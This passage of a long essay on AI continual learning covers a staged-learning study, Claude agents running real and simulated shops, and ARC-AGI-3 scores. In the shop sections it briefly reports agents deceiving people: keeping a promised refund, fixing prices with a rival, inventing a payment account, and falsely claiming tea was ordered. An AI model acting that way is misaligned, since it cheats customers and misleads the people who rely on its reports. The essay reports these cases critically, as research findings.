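Some researchers are copying this division of labour. Google's Titans design adds a small memory network whose weights change when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, another Google project, gives a model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny for a model today. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told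 the publication Transformer that the approach probably just makes a model forget a little less. He thinks a system that learned as people do would also have to gather its own training data and work out what problem it was solving.

### Eight methods on one model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares these approaches directly. The researchers took Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and taught it in stages with eight methods. Two methods rewrote its instructions, four changed all its weights, and two used forms of context compression. After every stage, the researchers tested the model on all the stages, which allowed them to measure forgetting as

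BWT = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ (R_K,k − R_k,k), for k from 1 to K − 1

where K is the number of stages, R_k,k is the score on stage k just after learning it, and R_K,k is the score on the same stage at the end. If a model scores 70% on finance after studying finance and 40% after moving on to biology, that stage contributes −30 points.

In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology, from 500 examples of each. GEPA, a method that keeps rewriting the model's instructions, raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Only SDFT, a form of self-distillation, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. The compression methods forgot less than GEPA but learned little.

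The second experiment is more relevant to the editor's job, because a client changes some preferences and keeps others. The researchers collected facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and facts that didn't. The model had to learn the changes without losing the rest. GEPA learned the most, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect. SDFT had been the most stable method across subjects, but its score on unchanged facts halved from about 0.30 to 0.15, so it seemed to damage knowledge the model should have kept.

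That damage disappeared when the researchers cleaned the data. Many of the Wikipedia "changes" were only formatting, and the scoring had marked nearly correct answers wrong. On the cleaned data, SDFT preserved the unchanged facts but failed to learn the new ones. Reinforcement learning did better, raising the score on changed facts from about 0.17 to 0.22 by the last stage. An AI editor that improved this little would still make most of the cuts its client had asked it to stop making.

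In a further experiment, the model predicted from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise or fall. With SDFT, it reached about 62% accuracy on years it had not yet been trained on, compared with a starting level near 50%. But each year had only 50 test reports. If the 62% is for one year, its margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the result could be chance.

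Notes helped when they came from experience. In a simulated Gmail account, agents had to complete chains of steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A larger Qwen model completed 46.5% of three-step chains with a playbook of lessons from earlier attempts, and 32.4% without it. Success still fell close to zero on ten-step chains. A program checked every step, so the lessons came from attempts with clear results, but a client's feedback may be vague.

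These experiments don't settle whether self-distillation could turn a session into a lasting skill. In this version of SDFT, the teacher was the model from the previous stage, which kept the student close to what it had already learned, while Patel's teacher would be a model with a whole session in its context. The researchers also tested only one small model without extended reasoning, and they warn that the methods may rank differently on larger models.

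### What the products keep

By late 2026 customers could buy versions of all three substitutes. ChatGPT and Claude store information from earlier conversations, and coding tools summarise long sessions. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public collections. Google lets companies adjust Gemini with low-rank adaptation on its Vertex AI platform. In principle, every client could have their own set of extra weights, since each set takes up no more space than a short phone video, according to Transformer.

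In *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram said that models are already intelligent enough and that the bottleneck is understanding new and changing contexts. Engram describes its models as always training, and aims to put a customer's context into the weights. This would be close to what Patel said nobody had shipped, but Engram's description is not evidence that its models learn as well as an employee.

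| Feature | What it keeps | Condition | Does the strict claim allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context window with past edits in it | Nothing after the session | Supplied context | No, because the edits are material to learn from |
| Skills written by people | Files of instructions | Supplied context | No |
| Session summaries in coding tools | A shorter record of the work | Carried notes, if the summary covers earlier jobs | Only within a single task |
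| Memory in ChatGPT and Claude | Information from earlier conversations | Carried notes | No |
| Gemini tuning on Vertex AI | Extra weights for one customer | Updated weights | No |
| Cursor Tab | One set of weights for all users | Updated weights | No |
| Engram | A customer's context in the weights | Updated weights | No |

Regular new releases don't appear in the table because they don't learn any one client's job. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a developer that retrains its model every month on successful sessions from all its users. This would improve the model's general understanding of how things work, which the essay calls its world model, but not its knowledge of the current situation, or world state. A monthly update could make an AI better at editing interviews and still leave it unaware that Patel changed his mind about subtitles on Tuesday.

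Forecasts of when models will learn individual jobs vary. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, while *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning through the weights may be closer than people assume. In Patel's sketch of how it might work by the end of 2027, an AI would work alongside someone for a week and, if it got a thumbs up, transfer what it had learned into the base model's weights. By the assumption used above, a week of text is only 150,000 tokens and already fits in a context window, so the hard part is deciding which of those tokens should change the model.

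## Running a shop for months

Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, have let Claude models run small shops. Profit is a clear measure of a shop's success, but a shopkeeper who orders the wrong stock may not find out for weeks, after the money is spent, whereas a video editor can get a client's criticism of a cut the same day. Nobody can restart a shop to find out whether a different decision would have made more money.

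### A fridge in Anthropic's office

The first shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. Under its instructions, Claudius had to make a profit by stocking popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, through Slack messages. It could also search the web and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

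The shop's full history would not have fitted in the context window, so Claudius worked with notes carried over from earlier, on things like the shop's balance and expected cash flow. The strict claim about breadth doesn't allow such notes.

The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods when someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk. But after an employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube and others joined in, Claudius quoted prices without checking the cubes' cost. It then bought many cubes that were to be sold at a loss, and this purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

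Andon Labs had much the same experience at other companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with total sales of just over $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in to help.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models, better tools and additional machines in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, but Anthropic conceded that the business still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom. The agent there started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism.

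### A boutique and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a physical store in San Francisco run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna received $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and it manages two human employees. The lease runs for three years at $7,500 a month.

The early accounts put the cost at about $13,000 but differ on what that figure means. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, calls it a loss and adds that Luna calculated the store had to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is about half of that daily amount. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes the $13,000 as money spent, which could include stock the store might still sell.

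Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In September a visitor from the local news site SFGATE found the store empty of customers and losing money fast, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays. Andon Labs' second venture, a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, started better, with strong trade in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). However, an AI-run café attracts curious customers who may not return.

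Claude's individual mistakes are more informative than its total losses, which don't show how much worse it did than a person would have. Nobody has had a human manager run either shop under the same conditions. Many of the office customers were trying to trick Claude, and an employee fridge beside the shop offered some of the same drinks for free. A new boutique with that rent could lose money for half a year under any manager.

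### Knowledge that went unused

Wide reading should have prevented many of the mistakes. A customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It went on charging $3 for Coke Zero after someone pointed out that the drink was free in the employee fridge. During a promotion at one of Andon Labs' machines, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a $1 order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and suggested using a high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode.

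If asked, these models could surely have explained why a shop shouldn't sell a $1 truck. Another case is more striking because breadth should have given the model an advantage over a person. An Anthropic engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and a second agent that acted as its chief executive were ready to go ahead until a colleague mentioned the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers have heard of that law, while a model trained on much of the web has very probably read about it. But the agents were deciding whether to accept a customer's offer, and nothing in the offer prompted them to think about the law.

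Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training Claude to be helpful, which led it to treat customers as a friend would. This would explain the discounts and the store credit, but it would not explain the eggs.

A few failures don't seem to come from a lack of knowledge or experience. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and it once claimed it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. Luna told callers it had ordered tea for a store that doesn't sell tea, according to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026).

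### Mistakes that came back

Other failures are closer to Patel's complaint about his editing tools. Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, and one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. It agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported an excess of candles at Andon Market in April. In June Resident listed repeated over-ordering of candles among the store's problems. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of an attendance policy it had written.

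Luna's lapse looks like a failure of memory. A person who had written the policy would probably have remembered it, and a model with the right note in its context could have applied it. The discounts are harder to classify, because Claudius may still have had its plan in memory when it gave the next customer a discount. The behaviour of the chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, supports that reading, since better memory would not have fixed its leniency. It was there to impose discipline and had announced that all financial decisions needed its approval, yet it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

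### Who did the learning

Anthropic changed many things between the two phases, sometimes at the same time, so the effect of each is uncertain.

| Change | Kind | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 replaced by Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Better model | Not measured separately |
| Purchase cost always visible in the inventory system | Tool | Meant to prevent sales at a loss; not measured separately |
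| Mandatory research before quoting a price or delivery date | Procedure | Higher prices, longer but more realistic waits; among the most useful changes |
| Customer database | Record of experience | Not measured separately |
| Chief executive agent | Supervision | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |
| Laser etching machine | Equipment | Made it much easier to profit from tungsten cubes |

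The better model was probably not enough by itself. The agent that sold the $1 Cybertruck was already running on Sonnet 4, the first of the two newer models. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals, which would have raised profits whichever model ran the shop.

The customer database is the only clear case of the shop recording its own experience. The procedures also contain experience, since Anthropic wrote them in response to what went wrong in the first phase, and it compares them to institutional memory. But people noticed the errors, worked out the causes and wrote the rules. Human supervisors did most of the adapting that Anthropic describes over those months. A firm that replaced a manager with Claude would still have needed someone to do that part of the manager's job.

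### The simulated machine

Andon Labs had started with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave a model $500 and a virtual vending machine to run, and charged it $2 a day. The model found suppliers by web search, ordered by email, waited for deliveries and set prices, while a program calculated how much customers bought. In most experiments, the model could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it had three kinds of storage for notes.

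In five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218. One person, who had never seen the task and spent five hours on it, ended with $844. The person covered only 67 simulated days, while Sonnet's runs averaged roughly 124. Per day, the person gained about $5 and Sonnet about $14. In early 2025, then, a model beat a newcomer on average, but it was much less dependable than that average suggests, increasing its net worth in only three of the five runs. In its best run, it identified that sales rose at weekends. In its shortest, it wrongly concluded that a delivery had arrived, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI because the daily fee continued.

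These breakdowns had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, which suggests that a longer window wouldn't have prevented them. Sonnet also wrote long daily summaries in its notes but never looked them up.

The harder successor adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and runs for a simulated year. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives final balances from early 2026 of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a summer version, models competed with each other, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The competition makes that figure hard to compare with the earlier ones.

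Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. Opus 4.6 made about 13% of that. Because the estimate assumes good play, it is closer to a ceiling than to what an ordinary shopkeeper would make. The only person with a published score did worse than Sonnet on the easier version of the benchmark.

Higher scores don't always mean better business skill, either. Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, and it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. Opus 4.8 scored much lower than Opus 4.7 but behaved better than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The post doesn't show that the good behaviour caused the low score. However, a real shop that cheated its customers would eventually lose some of them.

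*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger simulation from October, put five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. The machines share one warehouse but serve different customers in factories, offices, housing blocks and similar places. The models have to learn from sales what those customers want, and they have a notebook for what they find out. Four of the five did worse than a conventional inventory program that follows fixed rules and has no broad knowledge. Shi and colleagues found that the models had difficulty turning feedback into better policies, the skill a manager would gain over the same six months. The test did not include any people or the strongest models of the time, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

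### Why a shop can't be rehearsed

A developer can restart Vending-Bench from the same first day any number of times. Each run takes five to ten hours and many can run in parallel, so the developer can change one decision, keep the rest the same and see the effect. A real shop produces one result a week, which also depends on the weather, the holidays and who was in the office.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a shop's weekly profit varies by about $100 for reasons unrelated to its prices, and a better pricing policy would add $20 a week. After n weeks under each policy, the typical error in the measured difference is

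σ · √(2/n)

where σ is the ordinary variation, here $100. For the $20 gain to be twice the size of the error, n has to be 200. Trying both policies would take one shop 400 weeks, or nearly eight years. Vending-Bench could supply as many simulated weeks in a day.

Patel built a general argument on this difference in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He was puzzled that models had improved more slowly at using computers than at mathematics and code, even though a program can easily check whether an agent bought the right item. His explanation is that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it at once in identical conditions. A thousand agents can each receive the same copy of a software project with a missing feature, but they can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and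 block them. Developers can build replicas of such sites, but doing so has taken a lot of labour. Amodei cited gains on OSWorld, the computer-use test, that make it debatable how slow progress was, and Patel expects replicas built by AI to solve the problem soon.

Patel sees no such solution for other kinds of work. Building a company, winning a court case and getting a candidate elected all require dealing with the outside world, and the result may come only after months or years. Nobody can replay an election campaign a thousand times with small changes to find out which speech won it. Models need a great many attempts to learn in training, so Patel concludes that they will remain weak at such work until they can learn from scarce experience, as people do.

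People can decide to change a price without running a shop for 400 weeks because they already know a good deal about why customers buy things. For most of them, one remark about the free Coke Zero next door would be enough. Broad knowledge ought to help a model most in cases like this, but Claudius kept its price the same after receiving that remark, even though it understood it well enough to reply.

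A simulator could supply the missing practice if it were realistic enough. In AutoVend, how strongly a product attracts customers at a given machine is

w = b · √F · min(1, q/5) · (p/p̄)^(−ε) · E

where b is the product's basic appeal there, F is how full the machine is, q is the number of units on the shelf, p/p̄ is the price relative to the usual price, ε is how sensitive customers at that kind of site are to price, and E covers weather and holidays. Shi and colleagues estimated the products' popularity from the sales records of 99 real machines, and their simulator came within 0.7% of total sales in weeks they had held back. But they chose the values of ε, between 2.4 and 3.5, without checking them against data. With those values, a 10% price rise cuts a product's attraction by 20% to 28%. A model that practised on this simulator would become good at pricing for customers who behave as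 the researchers assumed. It would also never meet a customer who proposes an onion contract.

### Whether general training carries over

Patel himself sets out a reply to his argument, which is that a model doesn't need to be trained on the particular shop it will run. AI companies train models on huge numbers of checkable tasks in thousands of different environments. They hope that this teaches general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors and ambiguity, and learning quickly from whatever is in the context. A model with those skills could start a business it had never practised running, just as a person does. At the extreme, it could have given Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning his 1948 Senate race than he could have come up with himself, or built SpaceX from $100 million in 2002.

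Patel considers this an open question, but he sees a hint against it in Amodei's remark that models may get worse when they handle longer contexts than they were trained on. He argues that if skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, it is unlikely to carry over from office tasks to founding a company. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was talking about the length of the text a model processes, and a developer can fix that problem by training on longer texts, even with no way for models to practice things like elections.

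The shops offer some support for the reply. Anthropic did not train any model specifically to run a shop for Project Vend, yet the later models were far better at ordinary trade. Part of that improvement came from the tools and procedures. Later models also made more money on Vending-Bench 2, where the tools don't change in the same way, although developers may now train models on similar business simulations.

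But if Anthropic is right about the cause of the discounts, the shops also show how general training can carry over badly. Claude had learned from an enormous number of conversations to give people what they asked for, and in a shop that habit lost money. Either practice at running businesses or learning from the losses would correct this. In Project Vend, people corrected some of it with stricter instructions.

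Running a vending machine is a mild test of Patel's argument, because many shops face similar decisions. A chain with several hundred shops could compare two pricing policies in parallel, get an answer within weeks despite differences between the shops, and give the result to every copy of the model. The founder of a rocket company or a candidate for the Senate cannot run hundreds of similar trials at once. Success with vending machines would therefore be weak evidence about those jobs, while the failures so far come mostly from lapses that a few instructions or a better memory might prevent. Andon Labs plans to give Luna's store each new model, so several generations will run the same business during the three-year lease.

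## ARC-AGI-3: games nobody has seen before

When Claude ran a shop, it was often hard to tell whether it lacked knowledge of business or the ability to learn from customers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games designed so that prior knowledge helps as little as possible. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task.) Players get no instructions and have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released the games in March 2026. The best models scored less than 1% at first, and in November one scored 100%.

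### Skill and how a system came by it

Chollet, an AI researcher, set out the argument behind the games in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can give an AI system almost any skill if they supply enough training data or build in enough knowledge, so its skill at one task is poor evidence of how it would do at an unfamiliar one. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his definition is

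intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × novelty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

where skill is the level the system reaches and novelty is how far the task departs from anything it has met before. If two people become equally good at an unfamiliar game, the one who started with less relevant knowledge and practised less is the more intelligent.

The definition puts prior knowledge in the denominator, so a model that owes its skill to broad knowledge gets little credit. This weakens the definition's challenge to Amodei, because employers pay for skill and have no reason to care whether an accountant learned tax law quickly or slowly. Efficient learning matters to them when the job requires something nobody could have taught the model beforehand, such as what a new client wants.

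Some critics of current AI make a similar point with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then, by one estimate, played the equivalent of 60,000 years against versions of itself. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. The critics call its skills frozen, whereas human opponents could study its style and adjust. Some top players suspected that this was why its win rate stopped rising. On this view, AlphaStar has the advantage over five games played in one sitting but loses it over a hundred games spread across a month.

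The ratio describes how much practice AlphaStar needed in training. A language model can also learn after training, from what is in its context window. We can't infer from AlphaStar's 60,000 years of practice how many moves such a model would need to work out a new game, which is roughly what ARC-AGI-3 measures.

### A maze with guards

Each game has an arbitrary four-character name. In tu93, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The controls in these games are at most five keys, an undo button and a click on a cell, and the player isn't told what they do. The first level of every game is easy, so a player can press a few keys, see which shape moves and notice what stops it. The game tu93 is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. To get through it, the player also has to work out how fights are decided and where a patrol will be a few moves later.

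ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played tu93 in a set-up that let it write and run programs. Astra started with a program to navigate the maze. It then added one for the rules of combat, one for the patrols' movements, and a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. The people who tested the games had no such tools, so this run isn't a fair comparison with them.

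The designers tried to limit useful prior knowledge to what nearly everyone has. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a player may need to know that objects persist, collide and fall, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". Each game also has to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

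### Scoring by moves

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. People can therefore solve 100% of the games in the sense that someone solved each one, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

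The score for a completed level is

S = (h/a)²

where a is the number of moves the model made and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. A model that needs twice as many moves gets 25%. ARC Prize stops it at five times the human figure, so a completed level is worth at least about 4%. Later levels count for more, and the last level of a five-level game makes up a third of the game's score. A model can earn a small bonus on a level by beating the human figure, but this can't make up for levels it never finished.

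The people whose play was used to set h had never seen the game, so the comparison is with newcomers. Nobody measured how well a person plays after a month of practice.

The score also leaves out much of Chollet's denominator. It counts the moves a player makes in the game, but not the trillions of words a model was trained on or the years a person spent growing up. The foundation tries to address this by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and making them unlike the public ones. If a game is new to everyone, earlier experience should help little.

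The score also doesn't count the cost of computing. Astra's best run in September cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. Human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

### From 0.5% to 100%

ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores for dozens of models. The table shows the main steps, with GPT-6 Astra's two results from September listed separately.

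| Month in 2026 | Model | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (as revised in April) | Official, no special tools |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Official, no special tools |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official, no special tools |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
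| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Not stated |

The list gives 99.95% for the GPT-6 family rather than 62.7%, so the scores from October and November probably also come from the more generous set-up.

Models that failed in the spring often settled on a wrong rule. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3* reports that Claude finished the first level of one game with the wrong idea that a click teleported its character, then failed the second level, where it had to match shapes precisely. In another game, it worked out that movements were mirrored but then made up a rule about drilling. Teleporting and drilling are common in video games, so Claude may have been remembering other games instead of observing the ones it was playing. If so, it is an example of Karpathy's worry that a model's knowledge hinders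 it.

By September this had largely changed. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected that models might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people.

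### Why one model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

Both September runs used the same Astra weights but different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the screen to the model and the model's moves to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

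OpenAI had studied these two settings in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did unexpectedly badly. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history had room for only about 42 screens. In a long game, Sol would lose the moves that had revealed the rules.

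With both settings on, Sol's score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI didn't publish separate scores for each setting. Astra's results suggest that hidden reasoning isn't the whole explanation, because it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

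The Next Web also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the plainer harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, and most of it presumably came from the model.

Chollet accepts the more generous kind of test within limits. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for these games or designed using knowledge of their format, but allows general settings that any customer can use, if the settings and cost are reported. The generous set-up is more relevant to paid work, because people at work remember why they took their last step, and customers who buy Astra can use these settings too.

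### Learning with fixed weights

Astra adapted to each game, getting better as it played, even though no one changed its weights. Training had fixed in those weights a general way of working out a game's rules. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats this kind of revision in light of new evidence as adaptation within a task, and distinguishes it from carrying an idea over to a varied version of the task, which it studies using the older ARC puzzles. A model with fixed weights can therefore adapt, so the argument from AlphaStar, whose weights held a way to play just one game, doesn't apply to every system that stops training.

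This is good evidence for Amodei's weaker claim, which allows for in-context learning, but much weaker evidence for the claim about breadth alone. Astra succeeded at tu93 because it found out how the patrols moved, which it could not have learned by reading about baseball or electronics. Breadth explains less of a model's success when that success depends more on this kind of learning.

Other models' scores support the same conclusion. In October a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, and in November Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55%. Both had solved more than 90% of ARC-AGI-1, the first and simplest set of puzzles. Like Astra, they are language models with broad training, so breadth can't explain the gap between them and Astra, though different harnesses may account for part of it.

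Some of these puzzles may not require broad knowledge. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC puzzles, that solved about 76% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, which needs longer chains of reasoning. In a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, a small image network won the competition with a score of 12.58% after learning by reinforcement which actions would change the screen. It succeeded partly because it was allowed many steps. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) puts the limit at 96,000 per game.

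Still, the designers didn't remove every advantage of knowledge. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote down equations for reflections. Astra invented a shorthand for positions, lengths and planned moves. Both used mathematical notation they had learned in training, without needing to know anything about the particular game. Broad knowledge of methods may therefore help make a model good at learning.

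### Were the games still new?

Another possible explanation for the rise, suggested by Chollet's own argument, is that the models gained their skill from training on a great many similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the foundation believes this happened with the two earlier sets, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colours by their correct names, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

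There is no comparable public evidence for ARC-AGI-3. The private games make it hard to memorise solutions, but a company could generate thousands of similar games from the public ones, and ARC Prize can't inspect the company's training data. In April the foundation argued that AI reasoning works only in fields where a model has enough knowledge and where its answers could be checked exactly during training. If that were right, models should have kept failing at unfamiliar games. Five months later Astra solved nearly all of them, so either the foundation was too pessimistic or the games were more familiar to Astra than to the human testers. Testing Astra on new games from designers who had never seen the old ones would help show which explanation is right.

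A different definition of AGI gives less weight to any single ability. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues proposed that an AGI should match the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's mind. They scored ten abilities worth ten points each, with long-term memory storage separate from reasoning and general knowledge. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got zero for long-term memory storage. Solving every ARC-AGI-3 game would not raise that score, because a model doesn't have to remember anything after a game ends.

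On this scale, a model that cannot store long-term memories could still score 90%. That score would be a poor guide to its value in jobs that depend on such memory. An estate agent, for example, has to remember listings from one day to the next, and that ability is more than a tenth of what the job takes.

### Feedback in games and in jobs

ARC Prize cautions that the games are closed-ended and deterministic, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Deterministic means that the same move in the same situation always has the same result, so a player who walks into a wall in a game like tu93 learns about walls from a single move. In the invented shop, by contrast, profit swung so randomly that it took years to tell which of two pricing policies was better.

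Players also see the result of an action at once, and nothing changes while they think. They know they have won because the level ends. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, so a model doesn't have to remember events from months earlier.

Programming has some of these features. A test usually finishes within minutes and gives the same result each time it runs on the same code, and a programmer can undo a change. Other jobs have fewer of them. In customer support, the customer replies quickly, but the next customer has a different problem. A video editor may learn that a scene feels slow, but not which of 40 cuts makes it slow.

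AutoVend, the simulation with 20 vending machines, included two models with known ARC-AGI-3 scores, GPT-6.1 Sol (96.37%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (72.44%). Four of the five models in AutoVend did worse than an inventory program with fixed rules, so at least one of these two did. A score as high as 72% on the games therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can learn from noisy sales figures over six months. AutoVend's software may also have held the models back, as the official harness held back Sol.

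GPT-6.2 Astra, which got a perfect score on the games, has done no better than its predecessor in some respects. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays complaints that the model interrupts long tasks with odd questions and repeats steps in loops, and reports that its score on an index of coding ability stayed at 53. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model gained 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam and 6.2 on a new version of GDPval. ARC-AGI-3 can't help explain these gains, because GPT-6 Astra had already solved almost everything in it.

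The foundation could make the games useful again by changing the feedback and keeping the puzzles the same. It could delay showing the effect of each move until 20 moves later, or make one move in five fail at random. People would also do worse, but if models' scores fell much more, that would mean their present scores depend a good deal on immediate, reliable feedback, which few jobs provide.
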